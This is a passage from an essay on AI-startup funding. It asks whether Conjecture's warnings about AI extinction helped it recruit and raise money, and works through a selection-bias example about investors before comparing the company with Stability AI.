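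Alarm about AI may have made Conjecture more valuable to investors by helping it recruit. The company hired heavily from effective altruism, where many people already feared AI and wanted to work on it. It could attract people who might have refused to build ordinary software at any salary, though the pay it promised meant they weren't cheap to hire. An investor could value that ability to recruit without sharing the recruits' fear. This makes it hard to tell whether investors were rewarding skill or alarm, since alarm may have helped to assemble the skilled team they were funding.

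Employees who join an AI company because it warns of catastrophe may later judge the company by that warning and leave. Before turning to satire, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) recounted that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, warning that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives". VandeHei and Allen reported that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to stop training new models altogether.

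Politicians' interest can also turn to frustration. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders, who were becoming a political liability. Those executives were still building the products they warned about, though, whereas Leahy's position was simpler after Conjecture closed.

### Why one company is not enough

Conjecture had few investors, and nobody outside the company knows how many others turned it down. This is a serious gap, because a company doesn't need to persuade the average investor. Suppose founders approach 100 people. If they say nothing about extinction, 20 invest $1 million each. If they say that AI will probably kill everyone, 95 refuse, but the other five are so impressed that they invest $5 million each. The alarm has reduced the number of investors by three-quarters but raised the total from $20 million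 to $25 million. If only three had invested $5 million each, the total would have been $15 million, and the founders would have raised more by not mentioning extinction. In both cases, someone who looked only at the people who invested would conclude that investors like alarm.

It is also hard to separate the effect of the founders' pessimism on investors from the effect of their skill, because we can't see how much the same three people would have raised at the time with a more optimistic view of the future. The closest comparison is Stability AI, which also drew on EleutherAI's people. It raised about $100 million in October 2022, four times what Conjecture seems to have raised in total. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, talked much more about making AI available to everyone than about extinction. But Stability AI had also just released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that millions of people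 wanted to use, while Conjecture had no product.
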